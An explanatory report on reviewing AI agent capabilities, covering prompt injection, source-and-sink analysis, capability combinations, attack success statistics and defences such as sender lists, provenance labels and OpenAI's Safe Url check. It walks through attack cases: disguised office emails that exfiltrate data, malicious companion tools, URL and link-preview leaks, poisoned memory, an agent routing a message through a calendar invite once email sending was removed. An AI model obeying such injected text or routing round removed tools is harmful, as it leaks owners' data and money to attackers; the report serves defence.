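# Questions to ask before giving an AI agent a new capability: sources, sinks, authority, retries and revocation

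## What is being decided when an AI agent gets a new capability?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools in a loop. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, pay an invoice or put new code on a live server, because developers have connected the model to software that does those things. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, makes much the same distinction between generative AI, which creates content for people to use, and agentic AI, which connects the model to other software so that it can act without a person stepping in.

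Someone has to decide whether to give an agent each new capability. Here, a capability is a kind of action or access that an agent has, such as sending email or reading a database. AI researchers also use the word for a model's skill, but in this report's sense even a brilliant model has no capabilities if it has no tools. Adding a capability can take a few lines of code, so it is easy to do without much thought. A design review should come first. In the review, a person or team works out what could go wrong once the agent has the capability, and changes the design or refuses the capability if the risks are serious enough.

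### An assistant that reads mail

Suppose a company runs an email assistant that can read and summarise its owner's inbox, and now wants the assistant to send mail too.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the loop such an assistant runs on. The application sends the model the owner's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. If the request calls for a tool, the model replies with a tool call, such as `read_email` with today's date filled in. Ordinary code in the application then fetches the mail and passes the text back to the model, which produces either an answer for the owner or another tool call. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, including everything it reads and does along the way.

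When a model is given access to a mailbox, it only outputs text that names an action, and the application carries out the action or declines to. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, calls the code around the model the "harness" and identifies it as the natural place to enforce rules, since every action that originates with the model has to pass through it. But the harness can inspect a proposed call and still miss what a remote service does after accepting it.

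On paper the change is tiny. The developers add `send_email` to the list, with one value for the recipient and one for the body.

### Why the review has to cover the whole run

`read_email` and `send_email` each look harmless alone. If an agent has only `read_email`, the worst an outsider can do by writing to the inbox is spoil a summary that only the owner will see. With both tools in one run, the agent reads text from any stranger who knows the address alongside the owner's private mail, and it can send what it has read to any address. The order in which the tools are added doesn't matter. An assistant that could send mail but took text only from its owner would become just as exposed once it could read the inbox.

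*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this point with a hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several capabilities and applies only when all of them are present. In an ordinary graph, each arrow starts from a single capability that is enough to obtain the next. In the email case, let u₁ be reading private mail, u₂ sending mail to any address, and f a leak, with the single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Let cl(A) be everything reachable from a set A when the rules are applied until nothing new appears. Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so each passes a check for f, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. Two sets of capabilities can therefore each be safe while their union is not, and checking them separately, however carefully, cannot rule this out.

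Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied this kind of privilege escalation for decades, but the proof newly shows that three capabilities and one rule are enough to produce it. Spera also found such joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool task traces from public benchmarks. This is evidence that tools commonly work in combination, but it doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous, which depends on what the tools do.

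Permission systems have the same gap. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes sequences in which every call passes its own authorisation check, yet the calls together give more access than any of the policies behind those checks was written to grant. UT Austin's lecture *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* gives an example in which the owner does nothing careless at any step. The owner asks for a summary of new mail, one message is a fake delivery notice with a hidden paragraph telling the agent to delete files, and the agent has a shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer.

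The review therefore covers the whole run as it will be with the new capability added. A review of `send_email` needs to begin with an inventory of what the assistant can already read and do, which is most of the work.

### Prompt injection

This matters mainly because agents do not reliably ignore instructions from strangers. Prompt injection is text that someone places in content an agent reads to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

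Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, tested almost exactly the assistant described above. They ran a public contest in which participants wrote emails to a simulated inbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about some topic, and a participant won if the assistant called `send_email` with a particular address and message. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from somebody else's email. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of those triggered the tool, and about 3,000 of these also got past the defences in place. One winning email, which contains nothing that looks like code, is a chatty note from "Nate", who is in trouble with the boss, needs a confirmation sent right away and promises pizza and beer.

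Newer models resist these attacks better. When the organisers replayed contest attacks, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini. Of 500 new prompts modelled on the successful ones, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and the rate may well have fallen further. But at a rate of 10 in 500, an attacker can still send fifty different emails for free and expect about one to work.

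The reason is that the owner's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first step, where the model converts each token into a list of numbers. A given token gets the same numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document, so the model has to infer from context which text to obey and which merely to process. Zverev and colleagues changed that step so that tokens from documents get different numbers. Across several mid-sized open models, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The change achieved this without any training against attacks, but it falls far short of a boundary that reliably stops them.

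Security engineers tend to compare this with SQL injection, an attack on databases. *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Java Applications with Static Analysis* (Livshits and Lam, 2005) gives the standard example. A web page asks for a user name, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database query that looks up that name. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by `OR 1=1` ends the name early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user's record. Programmers can prevent this completely by fixing the structure of the query in advance and leaving a slot for the name. The database can then treat whatever fills the slot only as a value.

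In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix is coming. A database engine treats commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

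The practical advice is therefore to limit what a successful attack can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to put the limits in ordinary code whose behaviour does not depend on the model. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may be a bad fit for a language model. The NCSC took the same position in interim advice of August 2026, telling organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

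David C also passes on a stricter rule from a social media discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot send mail from the owner's account, so an assistant that has read a stranger's mail could not either. The rule is simple but very restrictive, since it rules out an assistant that reads a customer's question and replies. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the idea's author as acknowledging that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Much of the work in a design review is finding limits that restrict the agent less than this one and still hold when the model is fooled.

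### Sources and sinks

Application security specialists have long called the two ends of such an attack the source and the sink. In the database example, the source is the function that reads the web form and the sink is the function that executes the query. Taint analysis checks whether data that an outsider controls can reach an operation where it does damage. Livshits and Lam's tool required descriptions of sources, sinks and how taint passes between objects as the program copies and joins strings. It then searched the code for paths from sources to sinks without running the program. It found 29 security errors in nine open-source applications and raised 12 false alarms.

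OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, applies the two terms to agents. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Their example of a source is an email about restructuring materials that asks the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". It worked in 50% of tests with one user request. They doubt that a filter could catch such a message, because spotting it is as hard as spotting a lie. They compare the agent to a customer service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the clerk, so the refund software caps the amount. Shadwell and Spânu are more hopeful about future models than David C is, but their design advice is nearly the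 same.

The concepts of source and sink carry over easily to agents. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose result may contain an attacker's content, such as `read_email`, and a sink as any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect, such as `send_email`. A reviewer could identify both for the email assistant in a minute.

Conventional analysis of the path between source and sink does not carry over to an AI agent. An analyst can follow a string as a conventional program moves it from place to place, but a model may copy what it reads, reword it, summarise a long document in two sentences, reduce a product review to the number 4, or ignore the text altogether. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts these outcomes into five levels and reports that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep lose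 track of the data at the call to the model. Treating every model output as tainted produces many false alarms. That approach scored 47.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%, while a method built on the paper's five levels scored 81.7%.

Cai and colleagues add two harder cases. First, an email can influence which tool the agent calls even if none of its words appear in the call, so the only real test is to replace the email with neutral text and see whether the agent still makes the same call. Second, an agent with a memory can store something in one run and act on it in a later one, which makes the memory itself a source. Their auditing program had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system, but they wrote the 400 test scenarios themselves. The program works from logs, so it can trace an attack but does not prevent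 one.

In a design review, it is probably still right to assume that any outsider's text in a run may influence any later tool call. This assumption fails in a code scanner because it gives programmers too many warnings across thousands of lines of code. A reviewer has only one capability to consider, so they can make the assumption and then look closely at the places where such influence would do harm.

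### The questions

- Which outsiders can put text in front of the agent? Each of them can attempt a prompt injection, so the answer fixes who the possible attackers are.
- What is the most harmful action the run can reach? This sets how much protection the design needs, and it is the question behind rules of thumb such as Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which restricts risky combinations of access.
- Can something the agent reads change a destination or an amount? A payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief may differ by a single value in the same tool call.
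- Whose authority does the action use? An agent with its owner's permissions can end up exercising them for a stranger who has none, a failure that security engineers call the confused deputy.
- What does a person's approval cover? Someone who agrees to "send the report" may never have seen the address it is going to.
- Can a retry make the same effect happen twice? A request can time out after the service has already carried it out, and a second attempt then pays the invoice again unless something, such as an idempotency key, marks it as a repeat.
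- What stops when the capability is withdrawn? Taking a tool off the agent's list may leave a working credential or a queued job behind.

These questions come from several fields. The ones about outsiders' text, dangerous actions and values that an attacker can alter come from application security. Authority and revocation are old topics in access control. The question about retries comes from distributed systems, the study of programs that cooperate over unreliable networks, where a slow connection can cause problems even without an attacker.

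No laboratory or standards body appears to publish these questions as a single list. The official guides cover some of the same ground and also address other matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises the NCSC's May 2026 guidance, under which organisations should settle before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. A team could assign all these responsibilities and still not notice that anyone with the assistant's address can write to it.

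## Which outsiders can put text in front of the agent?

Outsiders can most obviously reach an email assistant through its inbox, but the assistant usually also reads attachments, calendar invitations, the descriptions of its own tools and notes it saved earlier. The simplest way to find all these inputs is to take a real run and list every item in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. Developers can print this text because the harness assembles it. The reviewer then asks who can write to each item.

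Teams usually know who owns a system and who may read it, but the reviewer needs to know who can put text in it. A company's ticketing system may be open to only fifty employees and still contain mostly text that customers typed into a web form. The reviewer should keep asking where the text comes from until the answer is a person or a group of people. "It comes from our database" isn't enough, because somebody wrote what is in the database.

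| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Attachments, quoted replies, and the display name, which the sender chooses |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post a comment or review there | Text that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the page's code |
| Support tickets | Any customer, and often anyone who finds the form | Employees' replies that quote the customer |
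| Shared documents | Everyone with edit or comment rights | Links that give those rights to whoever holds them |
| Code and code comments | Everyone whose changes the project accepts, and the authors of the libraries it uses | Bug reports and the notes that programmers attach to changes |
| Tool results | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool | Error messages and file names |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer and whoever runs the server they load from | Changes after installation |
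| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent had read when it saved the entry | Entries from runs for a different task or user |
| Messages from other agents | Everyone who can write to anything those agents read | Summaries, which no longer look like a stranger's text |

The owner's messages also belong on the list, because people paste other people's text into them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the developer's tests of the model, states that the model did about as well as its predecessor or better on every prompt injection test in the document, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions that a user has pasted into the prompt. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a reason why pasted text is harder to defend against. When a tool fetches a web page, the software marks the page as a tool result,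 which signals to the model that the text came from elsewhere. If an employee pastes in a job application and asks for a summary, the application arrives as part of the user's message, and the model has only the wording to distinguish it from the user's instructions. Digital Matters found no figure for how much worse the new model is at resisting pasted instructions.

### Indirect routes

Some rows in the table are easy to get wrong because the outsider and the agent never interact directly. Suppose a manager asks an agent how many refunds the company made last week and why. The agent queries an internal database that no outsider can log in to, but customers fill in the "reason for refund" column themselves. If a customer types an instruction there, the agent reads it just as it would if they had emailed it.

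If an agent has memory, an outsider's text can affect what it does days after it reads the text. Suppose an assistant summarises a stranger's email on Monday and saves a note that a supplier has changed its bank. On Friday the owner asks it to pay that supplier. The assistant fetches nothing from a stranger on Friday, so a reviewer who checks only what it fetched that day will see no problem. Developers can make this route visible by saving, with each memory entry, a record of what the agent had read when it wrote the entry. This is a simple form of the tracking labels that some agent systems attach to data.

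Much the same applies to messages between agents. If a research agent browses the web and reports to the email assistant, anyone who can edit a page the research agent visits can try to influence the assistant. The assistant is exposed to every source used by the agents that send it messages, including sources that another team added without telling anyone.

A tool's developer can put text in front of the agent through the tool's description, which people tend to think of as part of the program. The model relies heavily on these descriptions to choose its next call. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) studied what a malicious developer could do with them. One of their examples uses YoutubeSearch, a real tool that takes a comma-separated list as input. They wrote a second tool, YoutubeSearchPreprocessor, whose description offered to help prepare that list. Agents called it right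 before YoutubeSearch whenever a task involved searching YouTube. The tool did prepare the list, but it also sent the search terms to the researchers' server, which could replace them. In the demonstration, a search for a presidential candidate became a search for that candidate's scandals.

To find out how common the weakness is, Li and colleagues built a program called Chord. For each tool under test, Chord writes a malicious companion tool, gives an agent both tools and tasks that suit the original, and checks whether the attack works from start to finish. They ran it on 66 tools from the repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. For at least 75% of the tools, the companion got into the agent's sequence of calls. Among those, it could collect data it should not have seen in 72% of cases and corrupt information in 68%, so each of these two attacks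 worked on roughly half of the 66. Several existing defences, including filters on tool output and extra warnings in the prompt, did not prevent the attacks.

The 75% is the share of legitimate tools that a malicious one can latch on to, not the share of tools that are malicious. The attack works only if a developer has already installed the malicious tool. The models in the study included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The study also found that, whichever model the agent uses, a tool can load its description from its author's server while the agent is running, so the model may read a different description from the one a reviewer approved. The harness can guard against this by keeping a copy of the approved description and, if the text changes, blocking the tool until someone reviews it again.

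Li and colleagues also note that the frameworks' official documentation recommends importing whole sets of related tools so that the agent can pick what it needs. This is convenient, but a developer who needs one tool and imports ten adds nine unneeded tool descriptions to the context.

### An attack that reads like office mail

A filter in front of the model is unlikely to be enough to deal with all these sources, though many teams hope it will be. The restructuring email from OpenAI's article, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers reported, shows why.

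The message opens with a wish that the recipient's week started smoothly and mentions some materials from last Thursday's meeting. It then lists several tasks. Two are ordinary: send the final role descriptions to HR by Wednesday, and check the budget with Finance. Another is to look up an employee's details. The text mentions the recipient's AI assistant only after the list, and it never includes the phrase "ignore your previous instructions". It claims that the assistant has "full authorization" to fetch employee profiles from approved systems and should submit the details to one of them.

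The 50% success rate comes from tests with a single prompt, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about "my new employee process". This probably helped the attacker considerably, because the user had told the assistant to follow every lead on the topic of the attacker's email. The rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would have worked with a narrower request.

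Early injections were much cruder. Someone would edit a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any AI agent that visited, and a filter can learn to recognise orders like that. To reject the restructuring email, a filter would have to check whether there was a meeting last Thursday and whether the company has a system for validating employee records, but it usually has access only to the message. Blocking every email that asks the recipient to send information somewhere would leave the assistant of little use, because so much office mail does this. Filters are still worth having because they remove the crude attacks and some of the better ones, but a reviewer shouldn't cross a source off the list just because it is filtered.

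### What people have found on the open web

Most of the injections that researchers find on public websites are not nearly this good. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published evidence of real attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google worked from a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, mainly static sites such as blogs and forums. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers searched the pages for known injection patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Some pages contained instructions for visiting agents to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google judged that command unlikely to succeed and wrote that it had mostly found individual site authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks, according to a passage quoted in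 Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

This is somewhat reassuring for a team whose agent reads blogs. It is of little use to the owner of an email assistant, because the survey did not cover private mail, internal documents or social media. A search for known patterns would also tend to miss the restructuring email, which follows none of them. Most of the attacks OpenAI observes against ChatGPT are attempts to get the assistant to pass secret information from a conversation to a third party, and the model refuses in most of the cases OpenAI knows of.

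Some text addressed to AI agents is well meant. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its article on web-based attacks it has observed by asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. This notice is still an outsider's attempt to steer any agent that reads the page. A filter that removed every sentence addressed to an AI would remove the warning and might well miss a subtler attack further down.

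### How often attacks succeed

An attack's success rate depends on the model, the task, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts, so a single percentage means little without those details. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is unusually useful because it varies most of these factors.

Gray Swan, an outside company that runs public prompt injection contests, built a benchmark from 1,804 contest attacks that had worked well across several models, spread over 37 scenarios. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. At fifteen attempts, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, and the models did not all run under identical conditions, but the gap is wide enough that the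 choice of model matters a lot. Fable 5.1's rate at fifteen attempts also varied by task. It was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tool calls, the type an email assistant makes.

Anthropic acknowledges that old attacks can make a new model look more secure than it is, so it also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then ran it on the newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. These were the results for Fable 5.1:

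| Test | Attempts per scenario | No injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Coding, Shade | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |

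The main safeguard is a set of probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second check examined the agent's outgoing actions. These measures help, but with the probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, which seems fair because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact deployment they are attacking, and two hundred attempts may attract attention. But the last two rows of the table are for the same model on the same tasks. Its failure rate rose about sixfold because somebody trained a better attacker, which could just as easily happen after a review.

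When a request triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity filters, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding results, all of the stronger attacker's successes came on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A team that picks a model for its resistance to injection should therefore find out which other models may answer in its place, and whether an outsider's text could trigger the switch.

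Newer and cheaper models are also improving. Digital Matters quotes Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Progress in small models matters because teams often give them high-volume jobs such as sorting mail, which expose the agent to the most strangers.

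### Repeated exposure

An attacker who can keep trying may get through even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gray Swan measured a 0.4% success rate for single attempts on Claude Opus 5. At a similar rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

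At p = 0.1%, the same 200 attempts have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%. That is a real improvement, but sending 800 more emails costs the attacker almost nothing. Since n counts only attacks, reading 200 honest emails adds no risk.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of how the others went, which is often false in the published tests. In the browsing test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts. Independent successes would have been spread over about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but all 29 occurred in 10 scenarios, where attacks worked 29% of the time. The same pattern appears over a longer series of attempts on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks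 succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth.

Some setups are weaker than others, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than the formula predicts. For a given average success rate, differences between setups can only lower the chance of at least one success, because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p. In an extreme case, an average of 0.5% could mean that every attack succeeds against one setup in 200 and none succeeds against the rest. An attacker who made 200 attempts on a randomly chosen setup would then have a 0.5% chance of success instead of 63%. This is reassuring about deployments in general, but a team can't tell from the average whether its own deployment is the weak one, so it has to test its agent with its own tools and typical requests.

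Attack attempts may also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees what happened to earlier messages can improve the next one, so p rises as the series goes on. When thousands of customers use the same assistant, a message that works on one of them will probably work on many, and their losses then occur together, before anyone has had time to react. Detection helps the defender. If someone notices the tenth strange email and blocks the sender, the remaining 190 never arrive, but this requires the system to report failed attacks to a person who can act on them.

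### Removing or narrowing a source

A better model lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by an amount that depends on the attacker. Removing a source stops every attempt through it, however clever the text, but usually also stops the agent from doing some part of its job.

A sender list is the simplest example. The harness passes the model only mail from addresses that the owner has approved. This blocks little useful mail for an assistant that coordinates a team of eight, but it would work badly for a sales team, whose most valuable message is often the first one from a stranger. The harness also has to verify that each message really came from the address it displays. Even then, an attack can get through if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account, or if an approved colleague forwards a stranger's email that contains it.

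In shared documents and issue trackers, the harness can filter by author and show the agent only what employees or trusted contributors wrote. This depends on the platform recording an author for each comment, and it fails when an employee pastes in a customer's complaint. It also prevents a coding agent from reading users' bug reports, which may contain details needed to fix the bug. Some teams may prefer to have an employee read each outside report before releasing it to the agent. The agent then still gets most of the useful information, but the reviews take up the employee's time, and the employee may be no better than an automated filter at spotting a well-written attack. The harness should pass on the exact version the employee read, since many platforms let the author edit a report afterwards.

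Using a fresh context separates reading from acting. The assistant summarises the morning's mail in one run, which has no tool for sending. When the owner then wants to write to someone, the harness starts a new run with the sending tool and nothing from the first run. If the two runs share no memory, strangers' text from the morning can't influence the new message. However, the owner loses continuity, because the agent can't follow a request like "Reply to the second one and say yes" if it has never seen the second email. Passing a summary to the new run would restore some continuity, but the summary could carry a stranger's instruction just as the original email could. Passing only a number or a choice from a fixed list leaves far less room for such an instruction.

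These measures combine fairly well for the email assistant. It can read everything when it only summarises, but when it can send email, it could read just the thread the owner has selected, which leaves the people in that thread as the main outsiders to worry about. The team should also switch off tools the job doesn't need and freeze the descriptions of the rest. An agent that answers questions from the public has fewer options because its job is to read strangers' text. Its designers have to get most of their safety from limits on what a run can do.

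## What is the most harmful action the run can reach?

To set those limits, a reviewer needs a list of the run's sinks, the points where it could take a harmful action or make a harmful disclosure. For each tool, the reviewer assumes that an attacker chooses every value, then writes down the worst call the harness would allow, which can be very different from the typical call. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on small models that pass hard steps to larger ones, grades the risk of each call instead of each tool, because the same tool may delete one selected file or everything.

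The list for an email assistant with a few extra capabilities might look like this:

| Action | Worst result | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected | How fast the harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | The owner sends it without reading it | Yes | The owner | Not until the owner acts |
| Delete mail | The owner loses records | Only while the mail is in the bin | The owner and colleagues | A whole mailbox in minutes |
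| Send mail to any address | A stranger gets private mail | No | Everyone the mail mentions | Seconds |
| Create a forwarding rule | A stranger gets all future mail | The rule, but not the copies | Everyone who writes to the owner | Slowly, perhaps for months |
| Pay an invoice | A thief gets the money | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | The company and the unpaid supplier | One payment at a time |
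| Deploy code | An attacker's program runs on a live server | The code, but not any theft of data | Every user of the service | All users at once |

The faster an agent acts, the more harm it can do before someone stops it. If each action can do up to L of harm, the agent takes r actions a minute, and t minutes pass before someone intervenes, the total harm can reach L × r × t. An assistant that sends 30 messages a minute can send 1,800 while its owner is in an hour-long meeting.

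For the other columns, reviewers can use the scale in Owiredu-Ashley's *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026). L0 is no harm, L1 is an attempt that a control blocked, L2 and L3 are reversible and irreversible effects on the user alone, L4 is an effect on another party, L5 is an action that gives someone new access, and L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise ranks changing permissions and creating new agents above moving money. Both are probably right to rank new access so high, because an attacker who gains it can do more harm after the run ends. But Owiredu-Ashley's scale ignores the size of the harm, so inviting a stranger to lunch (L4) ranks above destroying ten years of the owner's files (L3). Reviewers can use it for a first sort, but they then have to adjust the order for size.

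Models aren't reliably more careful with the worst actions. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) took records of agents doing ordinary tasks, with no attacker, changed one feature of the situation at a time, and asked 20 models for the next step. Removing the check that would have caught a bad action before it took effect made 52.3% of the previously safe cases unsafe.

### What counts as reachable

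The most harmful action often takes several tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them, of which 302 needed more than one tool. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. A programmer might take the same steps, but they let whoever wrote the file run a program on the user's machine. Some of the tested attacks come from a malicious user instead of an outside document, so the count covers more than prompt injection.

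Private data can also get out through a series of permitted steps. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web and emails a summary of both to a distribution list. They call this "permission laundering", because the summary no longer carries the spreadsheet's restrictions. They propose labelling each value with the sinks it may still reach, and allowing a value made from several others to reach only the sinks that all of them may reach. If the harness may display salaries but not send them, and may do either with public news, it may display a summary of the two but not send it.

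With this system in place, attacks on five models succeeded in 0–4.8% of cases, compared with 25–68% without it. The software enforces descriptions of what each tool can read and where it can send things, so the result depends heavily on someone getting those descriptions right. In one test, expert descriptions blocked every attack, while naive ones blocked only 27.3%.

A tool that runs code makes the inventory much longer. It can do anything the account it runs under can do, including reading saved passwords and connecting to other machines. Removing `send_email` achieves little if the agent still has a shell and can write a script that sends mail. The reviewer therefore has to list the account's permissions and network connections as well as the agent's tools. *Clinejection* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a similar case in which an attacker could compromise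 the production releases of Cline, a coding agent, by prompting another agent that sorted incoming issues.

A run can also reach harmful actions through handoffs between agents. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Only the email agent reads suppliers' mail, and it has no other tools. It passes invoices to an invoice agent, which reports to a coordinator that can change the bank's list of payees. Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to update the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No money was lost during the test, because each invoice had already been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

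Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that contains no model and extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. The experiment used one attack email and an old model, GPT-4o mini. A newer model might well act on the note less often, but the route to the payee list would still exist.

### Sinks that look harmless

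Reviewers easily overlook that tools that seem only to read can also send data out. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends the site the full URL, which can contain data. If an attacker persuades an agent to open `attacker.example/collect?data=` followed by the owner's home address, the attacker can read the home address in the site's logs. Loading an image can leak data in the same way.

The fetch may not need a tool call. Slack and Discord retrieve links posted in a chat to show a title and a picture, as Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. An agent that posts a link there can leak data before anyone clicks. The developer can turn these previews off for the agent's Slack messages, but has to know they are a risk.

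Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often an agent would leak in this way. They asked it to summarise web pages whose hidden descriptions contained instructions to send a secret elsewhere. The secret leaked in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the leaks because the answer looked like a normal summary. The agent used a small model and had the secret in plain view, so 89% is not a fair estimate for a current product. The failure of the output checks applies more generally, because checking the final answer doesn't show what the agent sent elsewhere. Restricting which sites the agent could contact worked considerably better than adding warnings to the prompt.

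An attacker can also use a harmless-looking tool in place of a dangerous one. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that took away `send_email`. The benchmark recorded no successful attacks, but it checked only for emails. In one run, the agent had invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the message in the invitation. This happened with GPT-4o mini; the three newer models in the study carried out none of the attacks even without the defence. The inventory is safer if it starts from effects, such as "text reaches an outsider", and then lists every tool that can produce them.

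Saving a note to memory is a sink too, even though nothing leaves the system. A later run that loads the note may have more dangerous tools, so the reviewer should rank a memory write by the worst action of any run that will load it, including runs of other agents that share the memory. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor and recommends logging memory writes as security events.

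### OpenAI's Safe Url check

OpenAI developed a check called Safe Url for leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites wasn't enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes use a link to a trusted site that redirects to their own. A strict list also produces many false warnings, so people learn to click through them.

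Safe Url looks at the exact address instead:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the crawler's records.
3. If it is there, the agent can load the page. The address existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
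4. If it isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning with the address and lets them decide.

In the attack above, the records might include the site, but they would not include the URL ending in this user's home address. The check doesn't require identifying the secret or deciding whether the site is honest.

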